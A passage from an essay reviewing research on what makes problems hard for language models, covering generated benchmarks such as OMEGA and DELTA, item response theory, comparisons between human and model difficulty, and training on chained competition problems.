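In the last row, a solver can do the training problem by listing cases according to how many c's the word contains. For the test problem, the list of cases grows with n, and it's much easier to count all the words of length n and subtract the ones that need more copies of a letter than the supply has. Three letters make 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times exceed the supply, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

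This is less radical than Boden's third kind of creativity. Counting by subtraction is a standard technique, so a solver who switches to it doesn't change any of the rules of ordinary mathematics. OMEGA's transformative problems test whether a model will drop a method that has worked well for it, which frontier research also requires, but they don't require the model to create a method that is new to mathematics.

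### A quintic that the usual method cannot solve

One of the transformative pairs is about finding the roots of a polynomial. A training problem asks for the solutions of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240 = 0. The familiar method is the Rational Root Theorem, which says that if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root, then p divides the last coefficient and q divides the first. This leaves a finite list of candidates. The solver tries them, finds that x = 3 works, and divides out the factor x − 3 to get the other two roots, 5 and −4/9.

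The test problem is x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The theorem allows only ±1, ±2 and ±4. Substituting 1 gives 27, substituting −1 gives −35, and the other four give values further from zero. The method ends after these six candidates without finding a root. A solver with perfect accuracy and unlimited patience would also fail with this method, because there are no further steps.

What works is to write x as t − 2/t. When the solver expands the powers, all the middle terms cancel, and x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x turns into t⁵ − 32/t⁵. The equation is now t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4. Writing u for t⁵ and multiplying through by u gives u² − 4u − 32 = 0, which factors as (u − 8)(u + 4) = 0. Taking u = 8 gives t = 2^(3/5), so x = 2^(3/5) − 2^(2/5), or about 0.196. Taking u = −4 leads to the same x, which is the only real root. (The paper describes the result as a quadratic in t², but it is a quadratic in t⁵.)

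The quintic was a harder problem than the cubic, even though its solution is shorter, so the length of a solution does not determine a problem's difficulty.

### Training on the familiar method

Sun, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each run used 1,000 problems from the two lowest complexity levels. They then tested the model on new problems like those in training and on problems of one of the three types.

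Some of the exploratory results were good. On logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the model started at 30% accuracy, and training raised that by 61 percentage points on puzzles of the trained sizes and by 53 points on larger ones. In geometry, the model started below 15% and gained 31 points within the trained range but only 8 beyond it. These larger problems were only one level above the trained range, and gains could vanish at higher levels. For greatest common divisors, training on the first two levels raised accuracy on the third from 6% to 10%, but training on the first four left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%.

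The models did worse at combining skills. In one setting, training raised accuracy on a geometry skill, counting the pieces of a rotated polygon, by nearly 70 points from 13%, and accuracy on a pattern-counting skill from 6% to 22%. But in most settings, accuracy on problems that needed both skills rose by a few points or not at all. In the two best settings, it rose from 30% to 38% and from 5% to 20%. When the researchers replaced both training skills in those settings with less related ones, accuracy fell instead, in one case from 30% to 12%. Training a small model on one task can evidently make it worse at another.

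Accuracy on the transformative problems stayed near zero after training in most settings. Only one setting showed a clear gain, of 10 points, and when Sun, Hu and colleagues read the model's solutions there, they found that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simpler variants. On matrix rank, accuracy rose by 56 points on ordinary problems but fell from 70% to about 40% on transformative ones. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can entrench a habit and reduce the search for alternatives.

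Each setting had only 20 to 50 test problems, but near-zero accuracy across several settings is hard to attribute to chance. A greater worry is that some problems may not need the new method they are supposed to require. In the transformative matrix problem, the solver must find the rank (the number of independent rows) of a grid of ones and zeros arranged like a chessboard. The intended insight is to write the grid as a sum of two simple pieces. But any solver who starts the usual elimination will notice that the odd rows are identical, as are the even rows, so the rank is 2. That may be why the untrained model did so well. An integration problem has the same fault. The solver must integrate (1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴)(1 − x + x² − x³ + x⁴), and the intended insight is that the odd powers cancel. A solver can get the right answer without that insight by using the method from training, which is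 to multiply out and then integrate.

So the drop in performance on matrix rank looks to me more like damage from narrow training than a loss of the ability to come up with new ideas.

### Later runs, and the blurred line between size and method

Sun, Hu and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025 without further training: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four struggled with the transformative function problems and some of the polynomial ones. More recent runs have used small models. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) gave 100 of the transformative problems to a version of OLMo3-7B and to copies they had trained on logic puzzles. The original model solved 42, and every version failed on the same 34. Most of those 34 were quintics like the one above or problems about where two complicated curves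 cross.

This fits the suspicion that the transformative set mixes problems that need a new idea with problems that don't. An ordinary small model can solve a good share of the set, and the problems it can't solve include the quintics, where the familiar method fails. The curve problems are harder to interpret. One has hundreds of crossing points, so a model could have the right idea and still miscount.

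Training on varied solutions seems to help. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) fine-tuned models on worked solutions that took either varied or similar routes, then applied reinforcement learning. OLMo3-7B solved 45.4% of held-out OMEGA problems at least once in 64 attempts after training on varied routes, compared with 39.4% after training on similar ones. Both versions had trained on other problems from the same pools, so this is only weak evidence about finding new methods. A cleaner comparison used a smaller model that had never trained on OMEGA. It did better on OMEGA's compositional problems when its worked solutions came from five different models instead of one.

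Maniparambil and colleagues offer a possible reason why ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't produce new methods. They used a classifier to label each stretch of a model's reasoning by type, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On hard competition problems, reinforcement learning on puzzles roughly doubled the length of unbroken runs of setting up, computing and checking. The model solved more problems than before, so longer execution helped. But hypotheses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08, and a solver needs both when the first method fails. Adding a reward for correct solutions to which the earlier model would have assigned a low probability brought both back towards their old levels.

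In OMEGA, too, a larger instance of a problem seems to call for a different method. In one exploratory family, the solver counts the ways of distributing letters among boxes of fixed sizes. At the sixth level, models scored zero however many attempts Sun, Hu and colleagues allowed. Yet a program that stores its partial results needs to consider only 36 distinct situations in a typical problem, and the researchers estimate that a model could write out the whole calculation in about 21,000 tokens. A solver who had only listed cases before would have to think of storing partial results.

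*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) identifies a related difficulty, which is that the number of steps in a problem depends on the level of abstraction people use to break it down. The quintic takes a handful of steps if "substitute t − 2/t" counts as one, but it takes a long search through ordinary algebra if the solver has to find that substitution by trying many. Anyone who argues that frontier problems need new ideas therefore needs to specify what those ideas are new relative to.

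### What psychologists found about insight

Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people for decades. In a well-known type of puzzle, matchsticks spell out a false equation in Roman numerals, such as III = III + III, and the solver must make it true by moving one stick. Most people try changing the numerals. The solution is to turn the plus sign into a second equals sign, which gives III = III = III. In *Information-Processing Explanations of Insight and Related Phenomena* (1992), Stellan Ohlsson proposes that people get stuck on such problems because their first way of representing the problem rules out the solution, and that they get unstuck by changing the representation, for instance by dropping the assumption that only the numerals can change.

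In *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) had volunteers rate every 15 seconds how close they felt to a solution. The ratings climbed steadily on algebra problems, but on insight problems they stayed low until shortly before the answer came. We would expect this pattern if the decisive step in an insight problem were a change of representation that doesn't build up gradually from the work before it.

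Other evidence suggests that people use much the same abilities on both kinds of problem. In *Much Ado About Aha!* (2018), Chuderski and Jastrzębski gave 318 adults 40 insight problems and tests of reasoning and working memory, the capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. Working memory accounted for about half of the variation in success on the insight problems, and reasoning ability was almost indistinguishable from the ability to solve them. The link was just as strong for problems that people said they had solved suddenly.

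If insight were a separate faculty, these correlations should be much weaker. But they are compatible with Ohlsson's account, because people with more working memory could test and discard more representations before forgetting where they were. They also give some support to training models on long chains, since such training improves the ability to keep track of intermediate results, among other things. However, correlations among people are not direct evidence of what a language model gains from practice. Insight puzzles also take minutes and require knowledge that nearly every adult has, whereas research may require knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

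### Generated problems that need a new method

Someone who accepts that ideas matter can still defend generated problems by arguing that a generator can produce problems the model has no method for. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on OMEGA, built a problem set called DELTA to test this. They wanted to find out whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a new procedure or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do with enough attempts.

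One part of DELTA comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun, Cao and colleagues turned it into a small programming language. One kind of component removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other kind adds a colour to the end. Because they invented the language and wrote new puzzles, no model could have seen solutions in its training data.

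In the family they studied most closely, the factory has to accept robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success made no progress, so the researchers first gave partial credit for the share of test tapes that a factory handled correctly. That score soon stopped rising, with almost no factory fully correct, and they switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

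The researchers call this sudden rise *grokking*, the machine-learning term for abrupt improvement after a long period of apparent stagnation. At their default settings of 48 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem, the flat stretch amounts to about 350,000 attempts. The 12,800 attempts before training had produced nothing. A zero in the chain can therefore reflect only how long anyone looked and where the model started, which seriously weakens the claim that practice can never supply a missing method.

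The result depended on having a suitable path. On a harder family, partial credit rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution. The researchers also tried replacing partial credit with practice on intermediate families. Practice on recognising repeated patterns, a family that already contained much of the idea, led to near-complete mastery of the target family. Practice on an equally difficult family, which involved reading the colours as binary numbers, did not.

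Partial credit shows the solver that it is getting closer, much like the rising ratings that Metcalfe and Wiebe's volunteers gave as they worked on algebra problems. People seldom know how to award partial credit on an open problem. The model also had 742 training puzzles that could all be solved by the same general method, so one lucky success could help with the rest, but a frontier problem usually doesn't come with a set of similar problems.

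DELTA tests the three types of generalization with a different task, in which the model writes a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes and predicts where they will be at a given time. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained the same small model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, and accuracy jumped after about 200 steps. In the exploratory tests, accuracy fell as the problems got harder, from 70–85% on basic problems to 50–75% on easy ones, 15–50% on medium ones and single digits on hard ones. The compositional results were far better than OMEGA's. On combinations the model had never trained on, such as a moving box with gravity, accuracy rose from near zero to 60–70%. The researchers suggest that a programmer can often combine two simulations by merging their code, while combining two mathematical methods may require a further idea.

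The model's score on transformative problems stayed near zero, as in OMEGA. In these problems, the ball starts in a position that makes its path repeat perfectly, for example straight up and down. Sun, Cao and colleagues think that solving them requires discovering new regularities. That isn't obvious, because an exact simulation should handle a ball that bounces straight up and down as well as any other. The failures might come from small numerical errors or from special cases that the program's collision rules mishandle.

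### Taking solved problems apart

Another approach is to collect ideas from problems people have already solved. *MINDLOOM* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats a problem's difficulty as an accumulation of small requirements, each combining something the solver must know with a reasoning step that uses it. A language model extracts these requirements, called *thought modes*, by working backwards through a verified solution.

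My own simple example of the procedure, from school geometry, is finding the area of the circle that just fits inside a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5.

The last step of the solution computes the circle's area from its radius, so the first question in the sequence gives a radius of 1 and asks for the area. The second question instead gives the triangle's area and half its perimeter, both 6, so the solver has to know that dividing the area by half the perimeter gives the radius. The third gives only the triangle's three sides. At each stage, the language model records what else the solver now has to know and do.

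Shen and colleagues started with 58,526 problems from 16 existing collections. They then trained a second model to judge which thought modes suit a question, and built new problems by adding thought modes one at a time to a simple question. They favoured modes that the new problems had used too little so far, to avoid producing many variations on the most common types. A model then attempted each new problem three times, another model marked the attempts, and the correct solutions became training material.

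They fine-tuned four small models on 9,230 such solutions. Given three tries at each of the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 10 before the training and 16 after. It solved 11 when trained on the same number of solutions to the original source problems, and 12 when the backwards analysis was left out, so the recombination appears to help. Training on OpenThought, an existing public collection of worked solutions, gave a slightly better result on this test, with 17 solved. MindLoom had the best first-try scores on all five general and scientific benchmarks for all four models.

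This is a good argument that many hard problems consist of reusable parts, but it is weaker evidence about frontier problems, despite the paper's title. Shen and colleagues call a problem "frontier-level" if current models can't reliably solve it in three tries. They discard any new problem that the model fails all three times, because that leaves them no correct solution to train on. They report that the model solved about half of the new problems every time and about 15% some of the time, so it already solved roughly three-quarters of the problems that qualify for training on every try.

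In Boden's terms, MindLoom combines ideas without transforming anything. The backwards analysis also starts from a known solution, which no solver has. Knowing the solution to the triangle problem makes it possible to see that the radius is the quantity to ask for, but someone facing the problem for the first time has to think of that. The difficulty of a research problem may lie mostly in choosing what to ask for.

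### Does rediscovery count?

In nearly all of these tests, the designer already knew the idea that the model had to find. The substitution that solves the quintic, for example, works only because 20 is a fifth of 10². If the coefficient were 21, the middle terms would not cancel. Whoever wrote the problem chose the numbers knowing the solution. Equations of this form are called de Moivre quintics, after Abraham de Moivre, who studied them in the early eighteenth century. A model that finds the substitution has either rediscovered or remembered a technique from that period.

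DELTA's invented language is a reasonable defence against models answering from memory, but rediscovery needs a separate answer. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history, and thought AI research should concentrate on the first kind. A schoolgirl who works out for herself how to sum the numbers from 1 to 100 has been creative, even though others did it before her. If a model really lacks a method and then finds it, the fact that someone else already knows the method doesn't make it any easier to find.

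The model can still benefit from the designer's knowledge, because a test problem implies that a fairly short solution exists and that the problem statement contains everything needed. A solver who believes this can stop a calculation as soon as it gets messy and look for a trick. People who tried to trisect an arbitrary angle with compass and straightedge had no such assurance, and the construction they were looking for does not exist. Designers can also plant only ideas they have had, so planted ideas are likely to favour those that come easily to people.

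Part of this objection does not apply to generated problems that a program can mark without a reference solution. A program can mark a Manufactoria factory by running it on sample tapes, so a designer could set puzzles without knowing how to solve them. A model that solved one would have found something nobody knew before, though the discovery might not interest anyone.

Applied strictly, the rediscovery objection would rule out every exam with an answer key as well as generated problems. Several of OMEGA's harder test problems, including one about colouring the corners of an octagon red and blue, come almost word for word from the 2024 AIME, where a person wrote them for other people to solve. Only problems that nobody had solved avoid the objection, and the ones that AI systems have recently solved are a better test of whether frontier problems need new ideas than any problem with a planted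 idea.

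## The case that difficulty depends on who is solving

A third view is that difficulty is a relation between a problem and a solver, whereas people who stress length or missing ideas usually talk as if each problem had a fixed difficulty. If the third view is right, neither a generator's parameter nor a human rating can establish how hard a problem is for a particular model. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) includes examples from two large open models from 2024, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Both got a third-grade science question wrong, about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already going, but correctly answered an eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river.

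Training can also change the relation, as it did for the small model that learned to solve DELTA's factory puzzles. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that the number of attempts allowed can change it too.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) adopts a modest form of this view, in which difficulty may be intrinsic to a problem but any measurement of it depends on who is answering. In the strong form, problems have no intrinsic difficulty.

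### Two solvers and two questions

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of solvers together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. If a solver has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

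When a solver's ability θ equals a problem's difficulty b, the solver has a 50% chance of getting it right. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by e, or about 2.7. Suppose Ann's ability is 1 and Ben's is −1.

| | Question 1 (b = 0) | Question 2 (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (θ = 1) | 73% | 27% |
| Ben (θ = −1) | 27% | 5% |

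A program estimates these abilities and difficulties from a table of who got which problems right, choosing the values that best fit the table. Only the differences between θ and b matter, so adding 10 to every value would change nothing. A difficulty of 2 therefore has meaning only relative to the group of solvers used to estimate it.

But the Rasch model doesn't go as far as the strong view. Question 2 is harder for both Ann and Ben, and would be for anyone, because each person's odds of answering question 1 correctly are e² (about 7.4) times their odds on question 2. If Ann were better at geometry and Ben at algebra, each might find a different question harder, and a single value of b for each question couldn't express that. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) gives each language model several abilities instead of one. There is some evidence that this matters more for language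 models than for people. In competitive programming, *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that models' ratings varied more between types of problem than people's did. The models were better at problems that require standard knowledge and worse at those that depend on noticing something specific to the problem.

### Thousands of models in place of pupils

Kordi and colleagues used the Rasch model with language models in place of pupils, using results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran open models on standard tests. Their six datasets were GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), ARC (school science questions), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Each dataset had 756 to 12,032 questions and results from more than 4,300 models.

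They then compared the resulting difficulty rankings with measures other researchers use, including school grade, expert ratings and question length. A Spearman correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The table shows some of the larger ones and some that conflict.

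| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with difficulty for models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasoning steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Number of reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |

The number of steps predicts difficulty moderately well in GSM8K, where nearly every problem uses the same school arithmetic and an extra step is mostly an extra chance to make a mistake. It doesn't work in MATH, where problems call for different methods. Problem generators usually produce problems of one kind, so step count may order generated problems very well, but that is no reason to expect it to order a mixed set of natural ones.

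The MATH results need some caution. The leaderboard used only the hardest of the dataset's five levels, and narrowing the range of difficulty tends to weaken any correlation. The paper is also inconsistent about answer length. The text gives its correlation of 0.56 on MATH as the highest of all, but an appendix caption describes the correlation as consistently negative.

Some of the human measures also poorly reflect what people find hard. School grade reflects when schools teach a topic, and the length of the right option in a multiple-choice test has little to do with how hard it is to choose. One MMLU-Pro question, labelled high-school level, was in the hardest tenth for models. It asks for the smallest sample that gives a poll a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1,536.6, and the options include both 1,536 and 1,537. A solver has to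 notice that the answer must be rounded up, and many high-school students would probably miss that too.

The choice of models is another limitation. Most of those on the leaderboard were small or are now old, and many were variants of the same few open models. Kordi and colleagues found that the rankings hardly changed when they used a random quarter of the models. But a random quarter contains the same kinds of model as the whole, so this doesn't show what a different kind of solver would find hard. A better check used two newer Qwen3 models from outside the pool, and their accuracy also fell as the estimated difficulty rose. The mix of models can affect the estimates, though. *RankLLM* (2026), which estimated difficulty by another method, measured how often pools of models agreed with the human consensus on which of two questions was harder. A pool of models of many sizes agreed 90% of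 the time, compared with only 38.6% to 64.3% for pools of similar-sized models.

### Causes that many models share

Even if difficulty is relative to a group, the group may be large and its members may struggle for the same reasons. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026) looked for such reasons in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*. They used the Rasch model to rank questions by difficulty, based on the answers of thousands of language models. They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to explain the difference between easy and hard questions. Another model judged which explanations applied to each question, and the researchers used those judgements to predict the difficulty of questions they had held back. The predictions accounted for 37% of the variation in difficulty in GSM8K and 58% in a set of logic tasks from BBH, but only 9% in Winogrande, where the solver has to work out which person or thing a sentence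 refers to.

About half of the GSM8K questions required the solver to use intermediate results in later calculations. These questions were about 1.5 units harder on the Rasch scale, which cuts a solver's odds of answering correctly by a factor of about 4.5. In the logic tasks, questions about ordering five or more things were about 1.4 units harder than the rest. Some of those tasks come in versions with three, five and seven objects, so raising the kind of parameter a generator controls did make questions harder for models in general. The largest effect in GSM8K, 3.7 units, came from the 1% of questions with a faulty answer key, which look extremely hard because correct answers are marked wrong.

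Cui and colleagues also edited questions to test the proposed causes of difficulty. In one question, Mishka buys three pairs each of shorts, trousers and shoes, and the edited version adds three shirts. Edits meant to make GSM8K questions harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and 14 of the 17 models did worse. Edits meant to make questions easier raised accuracy from 26% to 58%. This is good evidence against the strong view, at least for school arithmetic, because the same edits made questions harder for most of the models. However, all of those models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and adding the shirts may make no difference to a current frontier model.

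### Training on one tenth of the questions

Kordi and colleagues also tested whether training at one level of difficulty helps at others. They split each dataset into ten equal bins according to how difficult the questions were for models, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time, and tested it on the other nine. They did this with seven Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and compared each model's results with its results before fine-tuning.

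The gains were generally largest in bins next to the one used for training. On MMLU-Pro, training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the easiest bin helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly from about the middle of the scale. When the training and test questions were far apart in difficulty, training could make the model worse. On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on easy ones. Training produced almost no gains in any bin on ARC, and on GSM8K it produced moderate gains for Qwen models but hardly any for Llama.

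Hase and colleagues, who mostly used human measures of hardness, had been more optimistic about easy training data. Kordi and colleagues suggest that such measures mix difficulty levels, so the questions people call hard include many that are easy for models. They also sort questions into ten bins, which allows a wider difficulty gap between training and test data than a split into easy and hard.

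That explanation is plausible, but the experiment has problems. Bins that differ in difficulty may also differ in subject. BBH is a collection of unrelated tasks, so its easiest and hardest bins may contain different tasks, and an apparent failure to generalize across difficulty could be a failure to generalize across topics. The bins were also small, with about 130 questions each in GSM8K and 76 in MuSR. The models could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which is too few for many competition solutions.

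Fine-tuning can make a model worse whatever the difficulty of the training examples. When Kordi and colleagues trained on MATH's own answers or solutions, every model got significantly worse, so they substituted correct model-written solutions wherever they could. The results give reason to doubt that easy examples always teach a model to solve hard ones. They are much weaker evidence about generators, which can vary difficulty while keeping the type of problem fixed.

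### Do people and models struggle with the same problems?

The best data on this come from South Korea's college entrance exam. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared 22 families of models with hundreds of thousands of examinees on 339 mathematics questions. The share of examinees who got a question wrong explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy when the models answered with little or no reasoning (a correlation of about 0.52) and 18% when they reasoned at length (about 0.42). The points that examiners had assigned to each question explained only 15% and 5%. People's results therefore predicted models' results considerably better than the official point values did, which suggests that Kordi and colleagues' weak correlations are partly due to weak human measures.

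Park and colleagues describe three patterns. Weak models that don't reason fail on almost everything, so their failures have little to do with human difficulty. Mid-range models fail more often on the questions that more people fail. The strongest models make fewer errors than people at every level, and their remaining errors depend less on how hard people found the question. That last pattern is partly due to the strongest models making too few errors to reveal much about difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 99.4%, which leaves about two wrong answers out of 339.

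Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that difficulty for people and difficulty for models diverge as models reason more. They used questions from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, and trained a simple predictor to estimate from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity how often the model would answer each question correctly. The correlation between this predicted difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 when the model reasoned little to about 0.45 when it reasoned a lot. But the predictor's correlation with the model's actual success also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, so part of the apparent divergence may be noise.

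Other comparisons give very different results. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.866 between the pass rates of AI systems and students on programming exam problems, although the reported significance level suggests there were only about eight problems. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) ranked eighteen Vietnamese school exams by average mark and found correlations of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.35 between pupils and three open models. Mathematics was the hardest exam for the pupils, who averaged 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. With only eighteen exams, a real but moderate correlation could easily go undetected. Comparing whole exams also tests whether models and pupils are good at the same subjects, not whether they find the same questions hard within a subject.

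In word puzzles, models solve some items that most people miss and miss others that most people solve. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch puzzles, models generally did better on items that more people solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgements got wrong. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used another kind of word puzzle and found that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time, though over 80% of people found them. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely between models than between any model and people.

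The Korean data also complicate the use of length as a measure of difficulty. When models reasoned, they wrote about 102 more tokens for each percentage point of human error. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, the number of tokens grew roughly exponentially with estimated difficulty. But a model may write more because it is stuck and trying one approach after another, so a long attempt doesn't show that the problem's difficulty came from needing many steps.

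### GPT-4o as a judge of its own problems

Someone who wants hard problems for a model could ask the model to write them. Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, tried this with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They gave it 21 problems labelled Hard on LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and had it write 385 new Hard problems based on them, with large inputs and tight limits. When they removed the comments about difficulty and asked GPT-4o to rate the new problems, it rated 384 Medium and one Hard. It had rated the real Hard problems even lower, with 321 out of 385 Easy, 43 Medium and 21 Hard.

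The study is weaker evidence about difficulty than those numbers suggest. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge how hard a problem would be for a fairly good human programmer, so its ratings weren't predictions of its own success. They also removed or paraphrased the numerical limits in the real problems. Those limits often make a problem hard by ruling out the simplest method. The researchers don't report anyone trying to solve the new problems, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4o wrote easy problems when asked for hard ones or wrote hard ones and misjudged them.

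Writing, rating and solving problems are different skills. *AutoCode* (2025) found that language models can write sound programming problems that they can't solve themselves. Newer models are somewhat better at rating difficulty, at least in school mathematics. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), four open models picked the harder of two questions 64% to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models play classrooms of pupils to estimate the difficulty of mathematics questions, the models that were weaker at mathematics gave better estimates, perhaps because strong solvers are worse at imitating mistakes they wouldn't make.

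A generator's parameter, such as the number of operations in a problem, avoids this inconsistency because it doesn't depend on who assesses the problem. But knowing that a problem has 20 operations doesn't show whether a given model will find it hard.

### A problem no model has solved

The relational view has the most trouble with frontier problems, because there are no successes from which to estimate their difficulty. In the Rasch model, the chance that a solver fails is 1 / (1 + e^(θ − b)), where θ is the solver's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. If every solver fails, raising b always makes the failures more probable, so there is no best estimate of b. A program can still produce an estimate by assuming in advance how difficulties are distributed, but it will give the same estimate to every problem that all the solvers failed. A conjecture that a model will prove next month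 would look as hard as one that will stay open for a century. More elaborate versions can do worse. Kordi and colleagues tried one with four parameters per question, and it placed questions that no model had answered near the middle of the scale.

The evidence doesn't support treating difficulty as wholly relative to the solver, which would leave little more to say about an unsolved problem until somebody solved it. Rankings from one group of models predicted which questions would be hard for the Qwen3 models, which were outside that group, and Cui and colleagues' edits affected most of the models they tested. Some properties of a problem are also the same for every solver, such as the minimum number of moves needed to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) mentions work that defines a problem's intrinsic complexity as the minimum number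 of computational steps needed to solve it, though nobody knows that number for an open problem.

Human judgement may be more useful. People who write very hard problems often rate their difficulty, as they did for the FrontierMath benchmark, and the Korean results suggest that human difficulty is most informative about models whose ability is close to that of the people tested. A strong model is well beyond school exams, but on research problems it may be close to the experts' ability. If so, experts' ratings could predict its failures there better than pupils' results predict its failures on exams. This is a guess, because an expert's rating of an unsolved problem is itself a prediction, unlike pupils' error rates, which record the results of many attempts at a question.

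## Does training on generated problems help with natural hard ones?

The claim that training on generated problems works can mean three things, and each needs a different comparison. If it means that the training raises a model's scores on natural problems, we need to compare the model with itself before training. If it means that the training raises scores more than the same amount of training on ordinary problems would, we need a copy trained equally long on ordinary problems. If it means that scores rise because the generated problems were made harder, we need a copy trained on easier problems from the same source. Only this last comparison bears directly on whether constructed difficulty resembles the real kind. If easy generated problems produce the same gain as hard ones, the gain is no evidence that the hard ones are like frontier problems.

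### Competition problems joined end to end

Motwani and colleagues chained school questions, and their small model gained a few points on competition problems. *R-HORIZON* (2025) chains the competition problems themselves. It takes problems with whole-number answers and finds a number in each that is needed to solve it. A program then replaces that number with the previous problem's answer plus or minus a constant, chosen to keep the number's value the same. In one example, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a pile, and the question is how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let Bob force a win. The answer is 809. The next problem originally said that Aya's walk and coffee stop take 4 hours, and the chained version says they take "the previous answer minus 805" hours.

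The researchers trained R1-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning on single problems, pairs, chains of four, or a mixture. By default, the reward depended only on the last answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 in chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48.3 | 33.3 | 93.6 | 90.2 | 11.8 |
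| Single problems | 57.9 | 47.9 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 8.4 |
| Pairs | 65.4 | 49.6 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 21.4 |
| Chains of four | 62.9 | 45.4 | 94.6 | 91.9 | 50.6 |
| Mixture of one to four | 57.1 | 44.2 | 96.8 | 93.1 | 47.8 |

On AIME 2024, the model trained on pairs of problems beat the model trained on single problems by 7.5 points, or a little over two problems out of 30. Its lead on AIME 2025 was half a problem, and it did slightly worse on MATH-500 and AMC 2023. Training on chains of four made the model far better at long chains, but it did worse than the single-problem model on three of the four natural tests. If longer chains taught the skills that hard natural problems require, the model that was best at long chains should also have been best at AIME.

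Pairs may succeed for a more ordinary reason, which is that joining problems is an easy way to get more use out of those the model has nearly mastered. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the rewards that reinforcement learning compares have a spread of √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at p = 0.5. A problem the model solves 90% of the time gives a spread of 0.30. If errors are independent, the model solves both problems in a pair of these 81% of the time, which raises the spread to 0.39. But pairing two problems that the model solves half the time lowers the spread from 0.50 to 0.43, and a chain of four lowers it to 0.24. A pair also gives the model two problems to practise on in each attempt, and the answers ended up about as long as those to single problems.

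The method also has a weakness, because each number stays the same as in the original problem and a model that has memorized Aya's walk can skip the token game. The researchers found models answering later problems correctly after getting earlier ones wrong, and they suspect the models had seen the problems in training. Another of their results fits this. Qwen3-235B-Thinking solved 93.7% of single problems from AIME 2024 and 92.3% from AIME 2025. If its errors were independent, it would solve roughly 72% and 67% of chains of five, but it solved 69.2% and 29.2%. Memorization of the older contest might explain the difference between the years, although the problems also differ. It probably doesn't explain the advantage of pairs, because training that required every answer to be right gave almost the same AIME scores.

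### From puzzles to competition mathematics

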